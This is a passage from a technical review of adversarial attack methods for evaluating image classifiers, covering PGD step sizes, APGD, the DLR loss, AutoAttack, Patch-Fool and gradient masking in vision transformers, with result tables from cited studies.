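8. Start again with new noise, as often as computing time allows. The attack succeeds if any run produced a misclassified image.

Some versions leave out the noise and start from the original image. A random start can help the attack avoid a poor local maximum, and using several starts gives it more chances to do so. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) ran PGD from three random starts and kept the worst-case result for each image. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, so 100 steps from five starts require 500 of each.

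The sixth step is easy to neglect. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack software, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that many implementations return only the last image, which may not be the best one. An attack can cross into a wrong class and then step back out.

### How far the steps can reach

A pixel value can move at most αT from its starting value in T steps of size α. If the attack starts at the original image and αT is less than ε, it cannot reach the outer part of the ball, so it tests a smaller budget than the study reports.

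*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) lists a PGD attack with ε = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, and five steps of 2/255. Together, the steps move a value by at most 10 grey levels, or 0.039. The attack has a random start, so some values begin close to the edge of the ball, but the noise is independent of the gradient. If the gradient at a value keeps the same sign throughout, the value ends on average about 9 grey levels from the original in the direction that raises the loss. Only about a fifth of the values can reach the edge on that side.

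This hardly mattered for the baseline, an ordinary ViT called DeiT, because the attack still cut the small version's accuracy to 0.8%. It matters more for Akkaya and colleagues' own model, a ViT that processes only selected tokens. The version with a target of using a fifth of its tokens kept 18.4% accuracy under this attack. A momentum attack with ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 left it with 16.6%, so the attack with three times the budget was no stronger. The 18.4% is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do against an attack that used all 25.5 grey levels.

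Ma took ten steps of ε/10 from the original image, which is just enough to reach the edge of the allowed range. A value reaches the edge only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If the sign differs once, the value ends 0.8ε from where it started. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for image models, used 40 steps of ε/10 with ε = 4/255, so a value could change direction several times and still reach the edge.

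| Study | ε in grey levels | Steps | Largest movement from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkaya and colleagues | 25.5 | 5 of 2 grey levels | 0.39ε |
| Ma | 0.25 to 1 | 10 of ε/10 | ε |
| *DRIFT* | 4 | 40 of ε/10 | 4ε |
| Durgule | 25.5 and 51 | 20 of ε/4 | 5ε |

PGD can be weaker than a single-step attack if its steps together cover too little distance. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports such a case for a small network that detects intrusions from tables of network traffic. Accuracy was averaged over budgets of up to 0.30 times each feature's standard deviation. FGSM lowered this average to 0.713. Ten steps of PGD lowered it only to 0.761 with a step size of α = 0.01, but to 0.674 with α = 0.10.

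With α = 0.01, ten PGD steps can cover a distance of 0.10. That is enough to reach the edge of any ball up to that radius, and the projection puts a value that overshoots exactly on the edge. The paper therefore can't be right that the projection weakens the attack by stopping PGD from reaching the edge when ε is small. The attack falls short at the larger budgets, where FGSM moves the full 0.30 and PGD covers only a third of that. The paper's recommended step size, α = ε divided by the number of steps, lets PGD reach the edge, but only if every step moves a value in the same direction.

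### Steps that are too long, and runs that stall

Steps can also be too long. In ℓ∞, a step of 2ε moves a value from anywhere in its allowed range to one of the two ends, so the attack tests only corners of the ball. In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran PGD with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of published defences, using 100 iterations and five restarts. A CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues still classified 44.9%, 44.8% and 46.5% of the test images correctly, respectively, so the attack with the longest step was slightly weaker.

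For a model by Zhang and Wang, the figures were 67.4%, 66.8% and 57.3%. The best step size for one model was the worst for the other, and trying only ε/10 would have overestimated the second model's robustness by ten points. Croce and Hein suspect that defences of this kind distort the loss so much that its gradient is a poor guide, and that large steps then work better as a partly informed random search.

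Extra iterations do not make up for a bad step size. In a test with 1,000 iterations, Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps did not give better final results. It is also hard to judge a model from a level loss curve. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified pictures of clothing for each of several small CNNs. Adversarially trained models with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients changed direction to a similar extent. The models differed more clearly in how many steps PGD took to cause the first misclassification.

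### APGD

APGD starts with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and Croce and Hein fixed the other settings.

The first step size η is 2ε, so the attack begins by jumping across the ball. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and mixes it with the previous movement:

zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · direction)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

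P is the projection, and the direction for ℓ∞ is the sign of the gradient. The second term, called momentum, keeps some of the earlier direction when the gradient suddenly turns.

In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm reviews the step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals begin at 22 and shrink by 3 each time until they reach a minimum of 6. At each of these checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

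- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval, that means 16 steps or fewer.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because shorter steps are mainly useful for exploring near a good candidate. With ε = 8/255 and a halving at every checkpoint, the step size shrinks from 16 grey levels to 1/16 of a grey level.

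The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a short run spends much of its time on long steps. Akkaya and colleagues gave APGD ten iterations at 8/255, which puts the first checkpoint after the third. APGD left the smallest DeiT with 16.8% accuracy, while the basic iterative method, with ten steps of 2/255, left it with 1.1%. The long early steps probably explain part of this gap, but the largest DeiT showed the reverse, keeping 8.8% under APGD and 11.0% under the basic method. An adaptive attack can give a misleading result if the iteration budget is very small.

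*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed schedule instead. The step size also starts at 2ε, then falls to almost zero along half a cosine wave. It returns to 2ε once, when the attack switches to a second loss, and falls again. This schedule needs no checkpoints, but it shortens the steps even when the attack is still making good progress.

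### When the loss hides the gradient

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. If z is the list of class scores before softmax, its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all other classes i.

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the expression almost vanishes. An ℓ∞ attack needs only the sign, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but it does matter when computers round. If the true class of a ten-class model leads every other class by 20, p_y rounds to exactly 1 in single precision and the first term disappears. At a lead of 110, the other probabilities also round to 0. The expression is then zero, and so is its sign, so the attack does not move.

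Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes none of the model's predictions but can make cross-entropy useless to the attacker. This is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. With cross-entropy, APGD and all the fixed-step versions of PGD left the same 78.9%, so no choice of step size helped. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss was enough to make PGD far more effective. (Rounding inside attention can cause a similar failure in ViTs.)

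The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids probabilities. It is the highest wrong score minus the true score, and it is positive exactly when the model makes a mistake. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being another word for the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the true class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 4, the DLR loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 or adding the same number to each leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of a chosen class, and the third-highest score with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores.

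Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. For attacks with a fixed step size, they tried three sizes, each with and without momentum. The best of these six versions on average used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, best fixed-step PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six versions |
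|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

With cross-entropy, the adaptive step lowered average robust accuracy by less than one point, while switching the loss to DLR lowered it by more than five. A few models account for much of that difference. One CIFAR-10 model kept 85.6% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 0.5% with DLR. On the model by Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the stronger loss, leaving 44.6% accuracy compared with 46.0% for DLR. Because a researcher cannot know in advance which loss will fail, it is not safe to rely on only one.

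Xie and colleagues propose another loss, the highest wrong probability minus the probability of the true class. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradient that lowers the true class and the gradient that raises the strongest wrong one. Their attack starts with only one of the loss's two terms, then switches to the full loss. They tested it on 29 adversarially trained models, including ViTs, and report that it consistently outperformed existing single attacks. Because the loss uses probabilities, its gradient also vanishes when p_y is close to 1. That may not matter much for adversarially trained models, which tend to be less confident, but the rounding problem could return on an ordinary ViT.

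### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** runs once for 100 iterations, without a target class.
- **APGD with the targeted DLR loss** runs for 100 iterations against each of nine targets, the wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- **FAB**, with the same number of targets and iterations, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget.
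- **Square Attack** changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein found that APGD with nine targets was stronger than the untargeted DLR version with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one model, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one.

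They then ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without adapting it to any of them. In all but one case, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the defence's designers had tested it with 200 iterations and 180 restarts. Most of the reductions came from the targeted DLR attack, which was never more than 12 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

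AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One of the 49 defences used a discontinuous function, which made gradients unreliable. FAB failed on every image, the two versions of APGD lowered accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

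AutoAttack has kept that role. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), a paper on a new defence, still uses it to measure robustness. The main complaint is that it is slow. Xie and colleagues write that running it often takes longer than training the model, which is one reason they looked for a stronger single attack.

Comparing attacks by their number of iterations is also unfair, because some need more passes through the model per iteration than others. Cinà and colleagues therefore counted every forward and backward pass and stopped each attack at the same limit. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each attack, they plotted robust accuracy against ε and measured how close the curve came to the best result from all the attacks combined. Only a few attacks did consistently well. Different implementations of the same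 attack sometimes gave clearly different results, and the researchers found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. To reproduce a success rate, a reader therefore needs the step size, the number of steps and restarts, the loss and the software version, as well as the attack's name and ε.

### Six attacks at one budget

Mahmood and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on ViTs and CNNs, each on 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, APGD, Carlini–Wagner, MIM (an iterated sign attack with momentum) and BPDA (which substitutes an approximation where a model's own gradient is unusable). The budgets were 0.062 for ImageNet (15.8 grey levels) and 0.031 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 grey levels). The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly after each attack. It omits APGD and Carlini–Wagner because both reduced every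 model to 0.0%. BiT models are large CNNs with extensive pretraining, and ViT-R50 combines a CNN with attention.

| Model | FGSM | BPDA | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, ε = 0.062** | | | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 224 pixels | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | 29.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 28.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
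| BiT-M-R152x4 | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031** | | | | |
| ViT-B/32 | 37.9% | 17.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.5% | 20.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 56.3% | 28.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| ViT-R50 | 40.8% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 66.0% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
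| ResNet-56 | 23.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 29.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The FGSM results mostly reflect how poorly a single long step works against each model, rather than how robust the model is. Under FGSM, ViT-L/16 kept more than twice the accuracy of ResNet-56, and BiT-M-R101x3 kept by far the highest accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models, but PGD reduced the BiT model's accuracy to zero.

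On CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 kept a few per cent accuracy under PGD and MIM, while every CNN fell to zero. APGD removed this difference at the same ε, so the remaining images had survived only because the PGD and MIM searches were too weak. Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check for gradient masking in the attention layers. It was weaker than PGD on every model, which gives no sign that masking was protecting the ViTs.

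The study's conclusion that ViTs are just as vulnerable as CNNs holds for these models at these budgets. Because every model scores zero, the results cannot show whether some would need a larger perturbation than others. Testing that requires strong attacks at much smaller values of ε.

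## What patches and attention do to the perturbation and its gradient

The projection and the step treat an image as a list of pixel values, so they work the same way for ViTs and CNNs. The two kinds of model differ in how pixel changes affect the output and in the gradient with respect to the pixels. A ViT splits the perturbation into patches and then mixes them through attention. Some researchers suspect that attention also degrades the gradient, which would weaken PGD and make ViTs look more robust than they are.

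### The budget of a single patch

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attacker can change every value by 4 grey levels, which gives the patch's perturbation an ℓ2 norm of 4/255 × √768, or about 0.43. The attacker can do this in all 196 patches at once, because the ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately.

Under ℓ2, the patches share one budget. The attacker can spread a budget of 6.1 evenly, which again gives each patch an ℓ2 norm of 0.43, or concentrate it on one patch and change each of that patch's values by 56 grey levels.

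The layer that turns patches into tokens is linear. If E is its learned matrix, a perturbation δₚ of patch p moves that patch's token by exactly Eδₚ and changes no other token at this layer. How far the token moves depends on the perturbation's pattern as well as its size, because E stretches some patterns more than others.

### How a change spreads

In the first attention step, token i receives the sum of Aᵢⱼvⱼ over all tokens j. Perturbing patch p changes the value vₚ, which reaches token i in proportion to the weight Aᵢₚ. It also changes the key kₚ, which alters the weights themselves.

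If token i spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens, only about 0.5% of the change in vₚ reaches it. The attacker can greatly increase this share by raising the score of the patch's key. If the other 196 scores are equal, a score 5.3 above the others gives the patch half of the total weight, and a score 9.9 above them gives it 99%.

A single key can attract nearly all the queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to queries and keys often forming two separate clusters. When a key is far from the queries, they all lie in roughly the same direction from it, so moving the key that way raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key closer to some queries would move it away from others.

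In a simulation with random tokens, the attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. Training moves models toward these conditions. The first layer's combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

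The effect can extend across a whole image. Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked the object detector DETR, which feeds a CNN's output into a Transformer. They placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch near one corner of 100 photographs and ignored any detection that mostly overlapped it. For one version of DETR, average precision fell from 54.4 to 2.1, so the model missed most objects elsewhere in the image.

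### Patch-Fool

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed the *Patch-Fool* attack around this weakness. It may change only one patch or a few, but it can change each pixel inside by any amount. This resembles an ℓ0 budget, except that the changed values must all lie in the same square. Their objective does not include the image box either.

The attack first chooses the patch whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all tokens and heads and computed on the unperturbed image. Fu and colleagues use an early layer because tokens in later layers contain a mixture of many patches.

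It then optimises the patch's pixels for 250 iterations to raise

cross-entropy + 0.002 × (attention paid to the patch, summed over all layers).

When the gradient of the attention term points against the gradient of the cross-entropy, the attack removes the conflicting part. Without this correction, adding the attention term weakens the attack. A one-patch attack left DeiT-B with 63.5% accuracy when it used both terms uncorrected, 22.1% when it used cross-entropy alone, and 19.0% when it used both terms with the correction.

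Fu and colleagues compared DeiT models with ResNets, a family of CNNs, on 2,500 ImageNet images. The patch results here use cross-entropy loss alone and the patch-selection rule that was most effective in most cases. For the ResNets, that rule chose patches by the size of the gradient. The PGD column shows an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with 20 steps and a budget of about a quarter of a grey level.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.001 | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
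|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.0% | 41.5% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.8% | 22.6% | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-S | 79.5% | 53.7% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 35.0% | 24.0% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| DeiT-B | 81.9% | 52.2% | 22.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 42.1% | 22.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% |

The DeiT models are more robust than ResNets of similar size under PGD and less robust under Patch-Fool. For the largest pair, however, the difference at one patch is half a point, which is within the sampling error.

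The parts of the attack that use attention contribute little to its success. Attacking a randomly chosen patch left DeiT-S with 7.4% accuracy, about one percentage point more than attacking the patch that received the most attention. Most of the damage must therefore come from the freedom to rewrite a whole patch. The patch's position matters more for CNNs than for ViTs. Lovisotto and colleagues found that moving a patch from the corner to the centre lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, but a ViT-B's only from 3.1% to 2.4%.

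Adversarial training against ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations helps somewhat. After training with a budget of 4/255, DeiT-Ti kept 22.5% accuracy against one patch and ResNet-18 kept 23.5%. Against four patches, they kept 0.7% and 2.7%.

### Concentrated and spread-out changes

Fu and colleagues then limited the change inside the patch, which connects Patch-Fool to ordinary norm-bounded attacks. The ranking of the two kinds of model depends on that limit:

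| ℓ∞ limit inside the patch | DeiT-S, 1 patch | ResNet-50, 1 patch | DeiT-S, 4 patches | ResNet-50, 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 grey levels | 66.8% | 51.2% | 28.3% | 15.0% |
| 16 grey levels | 60.6% | 43.7% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| 32 grey levels | 45.8% | 35.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 128 grey levels | 14.5% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| None | 6.3% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

At 8 grey levels, DeiT-S is the more robust model. With one patch, ResNet-50 overtakes it somewhere between 32 and 128 grey levels, and with four patches between 16 and 32. (The last two entries for ResNet-50 also show that the search was imperfect, because removing a limit cannot make a model truly more robust.)

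The number of changed pixels per patch has a similar effect. A patch has 256 pixels, and another version of the attack changed about 250. When those pixels were all in one patch, accuracy was 7.9% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. When they were spread over 32 patches, accuracy was 2.1% for DeiT-S and 0.4% for ResNet-50.

Concentrating an ℓ2 budget in one patch is usually a poor choice for an attacker, even against a ViT. DeiT-S kept 22.8% accuracy when a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4 was confined to a single patch, and 0.3% when the same norm was spread over four patches. Ordinary PGD with ε = 0.005 left 2.9% accuracy with a perturbation that covers the whole image and has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.9. Patch-Fool thus exposes a weakness of ViTs to large local changes, but it gives no reason to expect them to do worse than CNNs under the small ℓ∞ budgets of the standard test.

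### Two routes for the gradient

Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. By the product rule, a small change in the tokens changes the output of attention by

the sum of Aᵢⱼ dvⱼ + the sum of dAᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The first sum treats the attention weights as fixed and passes the change through the values. The second accounts for the change in the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the second sum to the first in pretrained models. In most layers, the typical ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08. It was higher near the end of the network, reaching 0.25 in the last layer of ViT-B and 0.10 in the last layer of DeiT-B.

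PGD therefore works mostly as if the attention pattern were fixed. In an example from Fu and colleagues that fits this, PGD with a budget of 0.003, less than one grey level, hardly changed DeiT-S's attention maps, while Patch-Fool changed them greatly. A budget of this size was still enough to reduce the model's accuracy to 11.4%, so an attack can succeed without redirecting attention.

To make better use of the second route, Lovisotto and colleagues added a term to the loss that raises the scores of the patch's key directly, before softmax. They tested it on 1,000 images with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, whose values could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. PGD took 250 steps with momentum. The version of the term that targets the class token's query had these effects on robust accuracy:

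| Model | Cross-entropy | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The model is the same in this comparison, so the extra successes reveal real weaknesses that the cross-entropy attack did not find. There are many more successes only for ViT-B, though, and adding momentum to PGD made a bigger difference. Without momentum or the attention term, ViT-B at 224 pixels kept 13.5%, and DeiT-B kept 36.0%.

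Patch-Fool's attention term did worse in the same test, leaving ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to its use of attention weights after softmax, where the gradient can be very small. They also replaced Patch-Fool's optimiser and kept the patch in a fixed position, so the test did not measure the full attack.

### When softmax saturates

The size of the gradient through the weights depends on the derivative of softmax. If sⱼ is the score of token j and pᵢ is the weight of token i, then

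∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ = pᵢ(1[i = j] − pⱼ),

where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. When one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, every one of these derivatives approaches 0. With only two tokens, their size depends on the gap between the scores:

| Gap | Size of the derivative |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the larger weight rounds to exactly 1 at a gap of about 17, so its derivative p(1 − p) becomes zero. The smaller weight stays above zero until the gap reaches about 104, where it falls below the smallest number the format can represent. In 16-bit half precision, the smaller weight rounds to zero at a gap of about 17.

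As with the loss at the output, small gradients don't harm an ℓ∞ attack if their signs are right. But a gradient entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel value unchanged, and an entry with the wrong sign moves the value the wrong way. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed as forms of gradient masking.

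Counting the zeros in the input gradient can reveal gradient masking. *SOAR* (2020), a paper on a training method, compared two models and found that, on average, all 3,072 gradient entries were nonzero in an adversarially trained model, but only 1,043 were nonzero in a model with gradient masking. The masked model kept 89.2% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 2.9% against adversarial images computed on another model, which should have been the weaker attack.

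### Why saturated attention does not block the gradient

A saturated softmax inside a ViT should not produce zeros of this kind on its own. Each block has a residual connection, which adds the attention output to the block's input. The derivative of x + attention(x) is the identity plus the derivative of attention, so the gradient has a direct path back even if attention contributes nothing. The gradient can also pass through the values, because a token with a weight of 1 passes on its value in full. Saturation removes only the information about how the attention pattern would change.

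Vanishing softmax gradients matter less inside attention than at the output. At the output, the cross-entropy gradient for every pixel passes through the same softmax and shrinks with it, and rescaling the loss can restore all the signs. Inside attention, the vanishing terms are added to much larger ones from other paths, so restoring a term of about 10⁻⁴⁵ would almost never change the sign of the sum.

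Rounding is therefore an unlikely cause of masking in attention, but saturation could still mislead PGD. If one score leads by 50, a small change to the scores has almost no effect on the weights, and the gradient correctly reflects this. But the gradient does not show that a larger change, still within the budget, might switch attention to another token. More precise arithmetic would not solve this problem, so the attack would need a different loss or a smoother model to take its gradients from.

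### Rescaling the attention scores

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that rounding in attention does mask gradients. They measured the gap between the two highest attention scores in a normally trained ViT-B/16, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The gaps reached about 40 in the first block, about 200 in the sixth, and into the hundreds in the twelfth, where the plot extends to 1,000. Many of these gaps are far above 104, the threshold beyond which the smaller weights would round to zero.

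As a remedy, they multiply the scores by a factor λ before softmax:

attention = softmax(λQKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values. They tested this on a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps of PGD and ε = 8/255. Their adaptive method, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), gives each block its own factor.

| Factor λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
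|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.71% | 66.78% |
| 1 (original model) | 87.43% | 61.10% |
| 0.1 | 87.22% | 60.87% |
| 0.01 | 87.01% | 59.43% |
| 0.001 | 86.79% | 60.14% |
| 0.0001 | 86.23% | 60.23% |
| AAS | 87.31% | 58.01% |

AAS chooses the factors before the attack begins. It runs unperturbed training images through the original model and a rescaled copy, and adjusts the factors by gradient steps to make the two models' internal features as different as possible. It measures that difference with an adaptation of LPIPS, which compares images by the features they produce in a neural network and is meant to follow human judgement. Jain and Dutta expect this to produce gradients that look more meaningful to people, a known trait of robust models. The link to rounding is indirect, because the objective doesn't measure rounding errors.

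AAS also lowered robust accuracy under PGD on other datasets, from 30.0% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 29.8% to 26.1% on the ImageNet subset. Under GAMA, a stronger attack that avoids the output softmax, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.8% to 57.6%. Running PGD on the original model for 1,000 steps did not lower accuracy as much as AAS did.

### Which model the images fooled

These reductions do not demonstrate masking, because Jain and Dutta computed and tested the adversarial images on the same rescaled model. They would demonstrate it if the images had been computed on the rescaled model and then tested on the original. Jain and Dutta write in their supplement that they rescale the trained model first and then give it to the attacker, with its weights and factors fixed. They add in the main paper that rescaling changes the model's function, which is why clean accuracy changes too. The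 58.01% is thus the robust accuracy of the rescaled model, and the original's is still 61.10% under the same attack.

The difference of 3.09 points could come from better gradients, a less robust model, or both. The small change in clean accuracy suggests that the two models behave similarly on ordinary images, but they could still differ throughout the norm ball around each image. In the main comparison of manual scaling, Jain and Dutta also introduced a bias by selecting the factor that gave the strongest GAMA attack. This favours less robust models, whatever the reason for their weakness.

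They report that the effect grows with the budget, from 2.4 points at 4 grey levels to 7.6 points at 16, and attribute this to stronger masking. A real difference in robustness between the two models could also grow with the budget.

The results for very small factors are puzzling. Multiplying by 0.0001 shrinks even a gap of 1,000 between attention scores to 0.1, which makes attention almost uniform, yet the CIFAR-10 model lost only 1.2 points of clean accuracy. If the formula describes what Jain and Dutta ran, and the scores in this model are no larger than those they plotted, then the model's accuracy hardly depends on its attention pattern, and saturated attention would mask little of the gradient that an attack uses.

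One could separate the explanations by running the images computed on the rescaled model through the original model and counting how many fool it. Jain and Dutta do not report such a test.

### Better evidence from large budgets and training

Two of Jain and Dutta's other results are more convincing. In the first, they attacked an adversarially trained model with 20 steps of PGD and raised the budget. Accuracy stayed above zero even at 100 grey levels, where the attacker can remove most of a picture's content, which suggests that the attack on the original model was weak. After rescaling, accuracy reached zero at around 60 grey levels. The test shows that PGD was failing on the original model, but it does not prove that attention was the cause.

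The second is their training method, AAS-AT. Every few epochs, it readjusts the scaling factors with AAS, and in the other epochs it trains on attacked images as usual. Jain and Dutta evaluated the resulting models with PGD and AutoAttack:

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with AAS-AT | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| TRADES | 60.1% | 54.0% |
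| TRADES with AAS-AT | 59.0% | 57.3% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also keeps predictions on clean and attacked images close together. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by more than three points, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from about six points to under two. Across three runs of the TRADES version, the standard deviation was 0.16 points. The method added about 1% to training time.

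This fits the idea that large attention scores make PGD less reliable, but it does not show that rounding is responsible, because smaller scores could also make training more stable or the model smoother. An attacker also does not need to rescale anything to find the weakness. On the model trained with PGD, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 53.1%, apparently without rescaling, while AAS lowered it to 54.2%.

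### Earlier checks for masking

Before this work, Mahmood and colleagues had used BPDA to look for gradient masking in attention, and found that BPDA was weaker than PGD on every model. This is a weak test of attention, because BPDA replaces layers that have no usable derivative, and attention already has one. They also describe the attack only in generic terms, without naming a substitute for any layer of the ViT.

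PGD's results are stronger evidence because it left several ViTs with no accuracy, and if an attack already fools a model on every image, masking cannot be hiding any further weakness at that budget. The step size is a simpler explanation for the few images that survived PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 ViTs. Mahmood and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/20, which add up to exactly ε, so any change of direction could leave a pixel value short of the ε limit. All of this evidence concerns ordinary models at large budgets, however, and Jain and Dutta found their effect mainly in adversarially trained models.

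Shao and colleagues argue in an appendix that poor optimisation of the attack does not explain the robustness of ViTs. They plotted the loss of a ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-18 against the number of PGD steps, with budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's. With larger budgets and more steps, the accuracy of the models they tested fell to zero. The plateau in the loss shows that the attack had enough steps, but a misleading gradient can also cause a plateau. The fall to zero is stronger evidence against this, because a model with severely masked gradients would keep some accuracy even at large budgets.

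Their results for other ViTs show that PGD can still badly overestimate robustness at small budgets. At ε = 0.001, DeiT-S kept 48.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but only 30.2% under AutoAttack. For Swin-B, a ViT that restricts attention to local windows, the figures were 38.8% and 2.4%.

Fu and colleagues ran the same comparison at the same stated budget and found much smaller gaps. DeiT-S had 53.7% accuracy under PGD and 51.9% under AutoAttack, and Swin-B had 47.2% and 44.6%. The gap was larger for ResNet-50, a CNN, at 35.0% and 25.4%. If attention were the main source of masking, the ViTs should have had the larger gaps. The two studies used different test images and numbers of steps, but these hardly explain the 42-point difference between their results for Swin-B under AutoAttack. A difference in software or pixel scale may be the cause.

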